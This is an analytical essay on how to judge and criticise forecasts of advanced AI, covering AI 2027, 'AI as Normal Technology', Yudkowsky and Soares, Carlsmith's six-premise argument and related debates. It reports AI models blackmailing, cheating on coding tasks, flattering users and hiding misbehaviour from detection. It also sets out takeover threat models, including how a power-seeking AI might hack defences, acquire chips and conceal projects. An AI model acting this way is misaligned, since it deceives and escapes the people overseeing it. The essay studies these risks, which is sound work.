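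*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote to clear up confusion about the essay, explains why they expect delays. Some come from people's habits, which change slowly but predictably. Others come from institutions, such as American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

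When the AI 2027 team asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and considers the lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a scenario makes sense only within the AI 2027 worldview. They think human choices could lead to radically different futures, so they don't try to describe one.

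That's a fair reason not to write about 2045, and they have made more specific claims that critics can test. But "decades" is a vague answer to how fast AI will spread. Without writing a story, they could say what share of a profession's work they expect AI to do by 2030, and how high a share would make them doubt their view.

### What would count against it?

Narayanan and Kapoor call their central thesis "almost tautological" and a weak claim. They say readers shouldn't become more sympathetic to it because GPT-5 disappointed people, or less sympathetic because of a breakthrough tomorrow, which is consistent with their argument because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. It also means that much of the news about AI models can't count as evidence against their thesis.

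Narayanan and Kapoor make two riskier predictions, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the forecasting comparison, the trained people may work as a team and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a team can already forecast nearly as well as the available information allows.

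Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting contests, so there's no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they hadn't meant biological limits. They count tools and training as part of human ability, so better AI can improve human ability too.

To settle this, the forecasters would have to specify which tools the human team may use. If the team may use the same AI it is competing against, it would probably match that AI, and the prediction could hardly fail. Limiting the team to a calculator and a polling average would give a clear comparison.

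In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Alexander's blog, two AI forecasters put the chance of a long-range event at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. This informal evidence suggests that AI can produce answers similar to a good human's, but nobody will know for years which answer was best. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, another post there, argues by analogy with sports that better methods may improve geopolitical forecasts only a little, but allows that someone who really understood AI might do much better on a question such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about elections and wrong about questions that depend on understanding a new technology.

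The persuasion prediction leaves even more room for argument. Giving to charity costs the donor money, but few donors would say that they had acted against their own interests. Even if AI raised far more money than professional fundraisers, the two sides might disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan has also said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. The date is useful, but someone would still have to decide which tasks the assistant must do and how often it may fail.

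### Critics who accept half of it

Several critics accept some parts of the forecast and reject others. In their newsletter in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about danger. The jobs argument depends on slow adoption, while the argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society prepares. As they point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so evidence of slow adoption doesn't rebut Thompson's view of the danger.

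*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, also accepts that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035. It objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is a normal technology, since a technology that arrives gradually could still change human life more than any earlier invention. This is a good objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't conflict with the forecast of slow economic change.

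Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is much harder to understand than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They write in their guide that normal technologies can have very unpredictable effects, and that the harm flattering chatbots have done to some people surprised most observers.

The AI Futures Project rejects more of the forecast. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it disputes six claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without aligning it. Someone could accept its argument about speed limits and still think that hospitals will take decades to change.

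Alexander considers self-improving AI a crux and was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't one for them, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. By the arithmetic above, that makes it at least a small crux for them. How large depends on how likely they think self-improvement is and how much it would change their view, and they haven't published either number.

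*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that exchanges like this go badly partly because comparing answers to the same conditional questions works less well if people divide up the world differently. The post proposes taking the structure of someone else's model and filling in one's own probabilities. Alexander could do this with the four stages of adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor with the milestones in AI 2027.

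### The joint article

In July 2025, people from both camps attended a two-day workshop and tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement.

The five authors agree on several claims about the next few years. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect automating part of AI research to speed it up only moderately, because other parts will hold it back. They also agree that strong AGI, if it arrived within a decade, would not be a normal technology.

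They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra's scores in September 2026 suggest they were right to take this possibility seriously. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

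Some of this agreement is less close than it sounds. All five expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the three who co-wrote AI 2027 agreed "only barely". At the time, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Two people can both say "probably not" when one thinks the chance is 40% and the other thinks it is 2%.

If those were the two sides' figures, the question would be quite informative. A reader who started with equal credence in each side would end up with about 62% credence in the 2% forecaster if strong AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, and about 5% if it had. Asking for probabilities might have revealed more disagreement at the workshop.

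The joint article also explains why much of the current evidence doesn't help decide between the two views. Both sides expected high benchmark scores, and Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26% of its AI research is consistent with both views because each allows for partial automation.

Full automation of AI research would be more informative, but the sides disagree about what would follow. AI 2027 predicts an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, to slow progress. Full automation would make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident, but the two sides could still disagree about the next few years.

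A more useful crux may be whether AI can become very capable without practice in the real world. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on Newman's blog, takes the essay to mean that each step in AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It also mentions the objection that a superhuman coder might develop general skills that let it advance quickly in other fields without much feedback.

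Researchers could test this before anyone fully automates AI research. They could choose an occupation in which companies have barely used AI, give a new model a few months of real, supervised work there, and compare it with experienced staff. AI 2027 would presumably give the model better odds than Narayanan and Kapoor would. Both sides could write down beforehand their odds and how far each result would change their forecasts.

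## Can an outcome be forecast without describing the path to it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but they don't claim to know how. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a long story about an AI called Sable. Their forecast is about the outcome, and it could be right even if nothing like the story happened.

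They defend this kind of forecast with an example from chess in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website. They say they couldn't predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, because they would have to play at least as well as it does. But they could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that in the real world, too, a smarter AI's actions would be harder to predict but its success would be easier to predict.

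They argue that a person can be unsure about every move in a chess game and still be confident about the result, even though the moves determine who wins, because nobody can work out all the consequences of the rules. In an earlier version of the argument, published by the Future of Life Institute, the chance you give each of a strong program's possible next moves should match the chance that it's the one that leads to a win. This method may tell you very little about which piece will move, but it assumes that the program will win.

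### What makes the chess forecast safe?

People can make this forecast because they know a lot about chess programs. They know that Stockfish is trying to win, and they have measured how well it plays. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The ratings come from a huge number of past games, so anyone can check how well the formula works. The forecast also depends on an equal start. A grandmaster who began with an extra queen would expect to beat a program that normally wins almost every game.

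A superintelligent AI's goal is unknown. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict", so they need an argument that nearly any goal leads to the same outcome. Rob Bensinger gives one in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve some extremely hard technological goal, such as building a fast computer copy of a human brain. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats.

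An AI wouldn't choose its plans at random, though, so Bensinger adds the premise that current methods are on course to produce AI whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of brilliant humans. A critic can challenge this premise with evidence about how training shapes an AI's behaviour, without imagining a takeover.

Nobody has measured the difference in strength either. titotal, the physicist who criticised the AI 2027 timelines model, complained that Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) treated victory by an early rogue AI as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. Bensinger replied with the example of Go, where only a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. After playing against itself for about 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero far surpassed what people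 had worked out in 2,500 years.

That is good evidence that AI can pass the human range quickly, but Go has fixed rules and roughly equal starts. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that success in a contest for real power also depends on the strength of the opposition. Humans would start with control of the world's factories, armies and data centres, and might have other AI systems on their side. We can't tell from any rating whether these advantages would be like the extra queen or worth very little.

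AI forecasters have no past cases to consult. The closest evidence is the history of humans and other species, and some people argue that chimpanzees' fate depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith, who is worried about AI himself, calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People will also control much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

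Someone can forecast the result of a chess game without knowing the moves, because the goal is known and the players have ratings and past games to judge by. The forecast about AI needs separate arguments to replace these, and it is only as good as those arguments.

### Can anything count against it before the end?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Yudkowsky to make predictions based on his reasoning about AI. Yudkowsky answered that reasoning to an endpoint did not let him predict the path, and Jack Rabuck, a listener whom MIRI quotes, thought that was the right answer. It is consistent with the chess example, but it leaves critics very little to check before the predicted endpoint, when everyone would be dead.

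Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the argument, because they founded the AI start-up Mechanize and say their critics think its work will destroy the world. They say Yudkowsky and Soares don't set out their premises cleanly or offer a theory that data could refute. The chapter with the main argument for misalignment spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but contains almost no research on real AI. Barnett and colleagues want the theory to predict something about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They don't demand evidence from the superintelligence itself, which would be unreasonable.

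In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by existing AI systems, including blackmail by an Anthropic model, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and extreme flattery from ChatGPT after an update. They say they would expect this behaviour if AI had "alien drives" that mostly but not entirely coincide with helpfulness, and would not expect it if AI were easy to make nice.

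Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are very human, and that most chatbots rarely do anything so bad. A commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent might also be disastrous for everyone else. That seems right. If AI has learned ordinary human selfishness, the theory of alien drives is wrong, but the danger remains.

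The two sides also disagree about how much an AI's good behaviour shows about its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that its friendly statements are weak evidence, because developers trained it to make them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies wants to poison the office. But people know from long experience that coworkers who bring in cookies very rarely poison them, and nobody has comparable experience with AI that is powerful enough to kill everyone.

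Still, if bad behaviour supports the theory, its absence has to count against it. Suppose a reader gives the theory a 50% chance, and the alternative is that AI is fairly easy to make nice but developers are sometimes careless. Suppose also that researchers would have a 95% chance of finding behaviour like that in the appendix if the theory is true, and an 80% chance if the alternative is true. Finding it raises the reader's confidence in the theory only to 54%, while not finding it would have lowered that confidence to 20%. With numbers like these, the appendix only slightly supports the theory, but the theory faced a test it could have failed badly.

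Yudkowsky and Soares seem committed to at least two claims about present systems. One is that AI trained to be helpful will keep doing things its developers didn't intend in situations unlike its training. The other is that developers can't reliably predict a model's motives from how they trained it. Researchers would have strong evidence against the second claim if they repeatedly made correct written predictions of how new models would behave in unfamiliar situations, even when the models couldn't tell they were being tested.

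Barnett and colleagues expect such predictions to succeed. They point out that evolution works only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts all the connections in an artificial neural network. They think training an AI is more like bringing up a child. A child raised where everyone thinks it's immoral to charge interest will very probably come to think so too. This argument is about a mechanism, and both sides could test it on existing models.

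Other evidence is weaker than Barnett and colleagues suggest. They wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI plotting to kill everyone, though they believe the theory would most naturally predict that people would. But Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between the periods before and after an AI can kill everyone. An AI that understood it was still too weak would have little reason to try, so a lack of plots is about what either side should expect.

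That distinction is another premise critics can dispute. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend time at a stage similar to Microsoft's, too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, while people notice problems and fix them. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Carlsmith also expects some early warnings, but he says they might stop because more capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect. Visible failures could then become rarer even if the systems were no safer. Counting failures won't show whether systems are becoming safer unless researchers can also tell when a model is hiding something.

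Yudkowsky and Soares seem most open to criticism for their record. According to Barnett and colleagues, they didn't foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems act friendly, and later said their theory had been compatible with these developments all along. A commenter defended them by arguing that some dangers can appear only in very capable systems, so part of the case has to rest on logic. That's a fair point, but critics of a logical argument need to know its premises.

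### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, argues in six numbered steps that AI might cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, whether or not it kills anyone. The report has no plot and names no company or country as the cause of the disaster. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

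The argument is about what he calls APS systems. These systems are advanced, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also plan, using a model of the world to pursue objectives, and they are strategically aware, meaning they understand fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people.

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the final result if Carlsmith became certain of that row's premise and kept his other five probabilities the same.

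| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
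| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He stresses that the numbers are unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

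In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't specify which premises had changed, but raising any one of premises 1, 2, 4 and 6 to 100% in the table would bring the result to at most 7.9%. So he must have raised his probability for premise 3 or 5, or for several premises at once, unless he was allowing much more for other routes.

### Attacking one premise

A critic can accept five of the six premises and reject the other. Someone who knows how companies build software might doubt premise 2. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that it's false, mainly because companies might do most work with collections of specialised systems that don't together act as a strategic planner. If the critic persuaded him to halve the premise's probability to 40%, his overall estimate would also halve, to 2.6%.

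A security expert could focus on premise 5. Carlsmith describes several obstacles that a power-seeking AI would face. It would have to hack past the defences of its time, which may also use AI. It might need more chips, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. It would also have to hide large projects from banks, governments and companies. A critic who thought these obstacles nearly insurmountable might give premise 5 a probability of 4%. That critic could agree that AI will do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and still put the risk at 0.5%.

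Evidence about one premise can affect others. If AI turned out to be surprisingly bad at hacking, premises 4 and 5 would both be less likely, so the critic should reconsider both probabilities.

Some of Carlsmith's premises aren't clear enough to check. He says he hasn't worded them precisely enough for a prediction market, and the clairvoyant from the clarity test would ask what counts as a "strong" incentive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches his premises to a list of related claims, some of them closer to what researchers can observe. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can look for in existing models.

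A numbered argument can also obscure as much as a story does. Premise 5 covers everything that governments, companies and other AI systems do after the first trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith considers several ways they might respond, but admits that their responses are hard to analyse in detail because so many people and systems are involved. His 40% estimate summarises all of that, and a critic might well ask for a few scenarios in order to challenge it properly.

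### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky distrusts this method and calls its problem the multiple-stage fallacy. The page *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a mistake by the forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

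Silver knew that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages, but people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds. Winning the early primaries would mean that Trump was much more popular than Silver had believed, so the later stages should have looked easier. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a post on Jeff Kaufman's blog, quotes Yudkowsky's original wording, which lists this error first.

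Another problem was that Silver's sixth stage, a contested convention, never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. Someone who never goes above 80% will give a ten-stage event at most an 11% chance, even if every stage is nearly certain. Yudkowsky advises against reasoning this way at all, calling it "a doomed methodology". Gary Marcus's calculation about AI 2027, with eight supposedly independent steps at 5% each, is a good example of the reasoning he warns against.

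Carlsmith knew about the fallacy and avoided part of it. He makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones and explains that his figure for premise 4 would be much lower if he weren't assuming premises 2 and 3. He also accepts that his product is a lower bound, because there are other routes to the outcome.

He is more open to the criticism that people tend to choose middling numbers. Five of his six probabilities are between 40% and 80%. If he had given 90% to each of those five, the result would have been 56%. He tried to check for this by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But he had been thinking about the six-premise version for a long time and tried to keep his answers consistent, so the agreement doesn't show much. A better test would be to give the long and short versions to different people, as psychologists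 did in their experiments on unpacking.

Yudkowsky goes too far if he means that nobody should ever multiply conditional probabilities. The arithmetic is correct, and some events require many things to happen. Carlsmith points out that using fewer premises, or guessing the final answer directly, can hide those requirements. Silver's error came from his inputs, and he might have made a worse one by guessing directly. A sensible precaution is to ask, at each stage, what else would probably be true if the earlier premises had come true.

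### Is survival the unlikely outcome?

Soares puts the chance of ruin from AI within our lifetimes above 90%, and he was tired of people assuming that he was predicting a long series of unlikely failures. He thinks humanity survives only if many separate things go right. Some leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AI safely and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to find every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers under enormous pressure have to tell real solutions from fake ones.

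Rabuck noticed the same reversal in the Patel interview. Patel thought extinction required a chain of events, so people could prevent it by breaking any one link. Yudkowsky thought survival required such a chain, so any one failure would be enough to cause extinction. This is what people mean when they call the case for ruin disjunctive.

Multiplying the chances of several successes can mislead in the same way Silver's calculation did, because successes tend to occur together. Soares raises this objection himself and agrees that the items on his list are correlated. A civilisation that handles one of these problems well will probably handle the others well too.

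Suppose there's a 10% chance that humanity is far more competent than it looks, in which case it will solve every problem on the list. Otherwise, it has an independent 40% chance of solving each one. The overall chance of solving any given problem is then 46%.

| Problems to solve | Chance of survival if the problems were independent | Chance of survival with shared competence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.7% | 15.8% |
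| 10 | 0.04% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 10.0% |

If the problems were independent, Soares could make survival look as unlikely as he wanted by listing more of them. If they all depend on humanity's competence, the chance of survival never falls below 10%. As he notes, adding problems can't bring that chance below the chance that he's wrong about humanity's competence. His assumption about competence therefore matters more than the length of his list, and he says an error in it is the most likely reason his argument would fail.

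This gives critics something definite to argue about. Soares thinks the American response to Covid, which he says included banning private tests, shows how badly governments react to a clear warning. On the other side, Carlsmith notes that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have mostly chosen not to clone humans. These examples don't settle how people would respond to dangerous AI, but historians could compare many more cases without knowing anything about neural networks.

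Critics can also say that something is missing from the list. titotal, for example, objected that a rogue AI might lose. Another commenter thought that Soares had left out slower AI progress, and early accidents that prompt a huge effort to prevent disaster. If any of these could save people even when the items on the list went badly, then the items aren't all necessary, and multiplying their probabilities gives too low a chance of survival.

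Bensinger makes a similar argument about how fast AI will surpass human scientists. AI could surpass them by being faster, better at mathematics or easier to copy, and any one of these advantages might be enough. It would stay near human level for a long time only if all of them failed. This argument is persuasive if each advantage is enough by itself. But all of them might depend on experiments that take months, and that shared delay could make them all fail.

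Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special, not about how to combine probabilities. To reach 90% through Carlsmith's six premises alone, someone would need to assign them an average of about 98% each. Asking Soares which premises he would rate that highly, and what other routes he has in mind, would probably locate the disagreement faster than asking how the AI would kill people.

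### Requests for a model and an argument

Several outsiders have asked for the case for AI extinction risk in a form they could examine. In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen discussed AI on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) reproduces in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain risk.

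*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes Cowen recalling that he asked many well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end. As far as he could tell, there wasn't one. He contrasted this with Covid and climate change, where people can examine a model's assumptions, decide whether they like the model, and test it against data.

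One commenter took up the challenge with a simple model in which AI's alignment improves at first, then rapidly worsens once its skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. The commenter reported that Cowen thought the model was cool but not actual evidence. Another commenter suggested Carlsmith's argument but doubted that Cowen would like it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* later put Carlsmith's premises into modelling software and expanded on them.

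Others thought the request was misguided. One reply said that nobody knows enough about future AI for a mathematical model to be more than a "pretense of knowledge". Another imagined someone asking, ten million years ago, for a model of how the descendants of apes would threaten ground sloths. There would have been no trend to extrapolate, since the two lived on different continents and a sloth could have crushed an ape. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* presents a model anyway, though its author at first suspected that one could be built to support any conclusion and that Cowen wasn't open to persuasion.

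Cowen asked for visible assumptions and a test against data. Carlsmith's argument makes its assumptions visible but doesn't provide the test, because his inputs are personal judgements. Turning them into equations wouldn't change that. During the pandemic, modellers could compare their predictions with new case numbers every day, but there is no equivalent data on AI takeovers. Parts of a model could still be tested long before any catastrophe. The commenter's model, for example, depends on deception growing faster than oversight, and researchers could measure both in successive AI systems. If oversight kept improving faster, that would count against the model.

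The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard source for the AI ruin argument, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger replied that a crisp deductive argument isn't really why people believe in AI ruin, and that they changed their minds gradually in response to many kinds of evidence, which differ from person to person. He still wrote out a deductive argument to help organise the discussion. It concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people do.

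He argues that without a breakthrough in alignment, such an AI won't value human survival, and that one that doesn't will want to kill everyone if it can. He also argues that without a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early systems powerful enough to do so. He thinks it's very likely that neither breakthrough will come in time, and concludes that early systems will very likely kill everyone.

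This version lets critics dispute specific claims. Barnett and colleagues mostly attack the claim about what AI will value, and titotal attacks the claim that early systems will be powerful enough. But Bensinger gives no probabilities, and premises that are each "very likely" can be much less likely to all be true. If each of his four main claims had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only a 66% chance by this route. For the conclusion to be 90% likely, each claim would need a chance of about 97%.

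## Must a critic answer with a scenario of their own?

Kokotajlo has asked at least two critics of AI 2027 to write a scenario themselves. The first was Vitalik Buterin, who had argued that defences such as air filters and disease sensors could weaken the bioweapon attack in the race ending. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the criticism on LessWrong and answered it point by point. He then challenged Buterin to sketch an alternative in three to five pages: one on the defences people could start preparing now, one on where the new story departs from AI 2027, and one to three on what happens up to about 2035.

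Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would run into problems if he tried to write a scenario. Buterin wanted people to have AI tools that help them resist manipulation by the leading AI. Kokotajlo thought a writer would have to describe who builds those tools and when, and might find that nobody could build them until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI could already be undermining whoever tried. He said he hoped he was wrong.

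Branching from an existing scenario takes much less work than writing a new one. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and its first complete draft was scrapped and rewritten from the start.

Kokotajlo also didn't require a scenario before replying, since he had already replied. Buterin's criticism had by then led Kokotajlo to agree that a real takeover would probably be messier than the clean attack in the story, and to reveal an assumption that the scenario leaves out. When Buterin argued that the second-strongest AI could help people defend themselves, Kokotajlo explained that he imagined the leading companies absorbing or crushing their rivals during 2028. Other critics can now dispute that assumption directly.

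The second request went to Tom Davidson, a commenter in the same thread, who had suggested that one of several misaligned AIs might make a deal with humans and expose the others. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, doubted that people would make a good enough offer, and said a short story in which they did might make it feel more likely to him. The experiments on vivid detail suggest that a story might also have made it feel more likely than it is.

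Davidson answered with arguments instead of a scenario, and he and Finnveden still narrowed their disagreement. Davidson wrote that an AI that gains little from extra resources might accept a modest payment, and that only a few people would need to agree to pay it. Finnveden, who had limited his own claim to resource-hungry AIs, accepted this. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, while humans might not.

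### Being right and being worth a reply

Kokotajlo's challenge came up again in the comments on a 2025 LessWrong post by Zack Davis about the broader complaint that some people criticise blog posts but rarely write any. One commenter objected to asking for a whole scenario from someone who disputes one part of a forecast. Their example was titotal's point that very different curves fit the same few measurements, which a critic can make without writing a rival to AI 2027. They thought even a small inconvenience could deter useful critics.

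Another commenter replied that detailed thinking about the future of AI is scarce, so the person who has done the most of it has the best right to ask others for a much smaller effort. They compared Kokotajlo to someone who redecorates a neglected common room and then hears complaints from people who never helped. Someone else replied that a person allergic to the new potted plants has a valid complaint and shouldn't have to redecorate the room to raise it.

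Both comparisons seem fair because they apply to different questions. The allergic person is right about the plants, even if they have done less than their share of the work.

Davis was mainly concerned with whether a criticism is correct. In an earlier post he had made a mathematical claim about a large class of functions, using a measure of size that has to be finite. A commenter showed that the claim was false by pointing out that some of those functions have infinite size under that measure, and didn't have to supply a better theorem to do so. Davis argued that the correction would have been just as good from someone without a degree, from an AI, or from a program that typed random characters and happened to produce it.

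He accepts that a critic's record matters when readers can't tell whether a criticism is correct. Oliver Habryka thinks they usually can't outside technical subjects. He argued that criticism is easy to produce, often wrong and slow to check, and that a vague objection tends to start a long exchange. Good original work is harder to produce and often easier to judge, so a critic's own work helps authors decide whether to spend time on a reply.

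Suppose an objection takes three hours to check, and one in ten objections from strangers is correct, compared with one in two from people who have done good work on the subject. A forecaster will then spend 30 hours checking strangers' objections for every real error found, and six hours for every error found by the others. If the strangers send code that lets the forecaster check each objection in ten minutes, their time per error falls to 100 minutes. A critic without a record can therefore compensate by making objections easy to check. Habryka also allows for this, and names computer security as a field where people can do well mostly by criticising.

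A scenario is also an indirect way to judge a critic. One commenter suggested looking at the person's earlier criticisms, which are closer to the skill being judged. Authors can misjudge criticism even after reading it carefully. The forecasters first replied to titotal that the critique wasn't strong enough to move their median significantly. They later added that it might, and the corrections that followed did move it.

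### A rival forecast needs a number

A better argument for expecting critics to offer something of their own is that evidence supports a forecast only if it was more likely under that forecast than under some alternative. If critics never name an alternative, nobody can work out how much new evidence should count for or against them.

Bayes' rule shows what the alternative has to contain. For evidence E, a forecast F and a rival R,

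odds of F against R after the evidence = odds before × P(E given F) ÷ P(E given R).

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. To calculate it, the critic has to supply P(E given R), a single number that can come from a story, a trend line or a hunch.

The corrected AI 2027 timelines model gives about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Suppose a critic gives 10%, and a reader starts out equally confident in both.

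| By the end of 2027 | Model | Critic | Likelihood ratio | Reader's confidence in the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superhuman coder arrives | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
| None arrives | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 44% |

If the critic had also said 30%, the result would favour neither of them, however different their stories were. A scenario without such a number doesn't produce a likelihood ratio. In "Plateau", one of CFG's five scenarios, AI developers run short of data, AI settles into useful but narrow applications, and by 2027 attention has moved to small, cheap models. Plateau is clearly a rival to AI 2027, but a reader who sees a surprisingly good benchmark score in 2027 can't tell how much it counts against Plateau unless somebody estimates how likely that score would be in a plateau.

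Some critics don't have one rival in mind and just think the forecast is wrong. That view covers many possible futures, so its probability for the evidence is an average over all of them. For example, a critic might think that if AI 2027 is wrong, there's a 40% chance that AI progress has stalled and a 60% chance that it is continuing at an ordinary pace. If a certain benchmark score has a 5% chance in a stall and a 50% chance otherwise, the average is

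0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%.

Imagining several futures in some detail probably makes an estimate like this more accurate, so critics have good reason to try it. But they can do that in private and publish only the 32%.

Other criticism doesn't need a rival scenario. Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 20% chance, then sees a model whose result seems four times as likely if the forecast is true than if it is false, and moves to 50%. If a critic shows that the result came from a bug, the reader should go back to 20%. The critic has changed what the reader should believe without showing that the forecast is false or predicting anything else.

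When forecasters claim that a trend supports their forecast, a critic can reasonably ask them for an alternative too. The trend supports the forecast only if it was less likely under that alternative.

Decision-makers need more from critics than a list of errors. A minister who learns that the case for 2027 is weak still doesn't know whether to plan for 2028 or 2050. Critics who want to influence the plan should give a date or a probability, even a rough one.

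### What different kinds of criticism cost

The AI Futures Project pays for criticism with or without a scenario. It promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to AI 2027, and its *About Us* page lists the rates. A critic earns $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The project is also willing to bet.

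One scenario therefore earns as much as 25 errors. That makes sense as payment for the work involved, but it is a poor guide to which is more useful, since correcting a single key error can move a forecast by years.

| What the critic offers | What the critic needs | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A named error | A way for others to check it | Whether part of the argument fails |
| A changed parameter | The model, and a reason for the new value | How much the result depends on that value |
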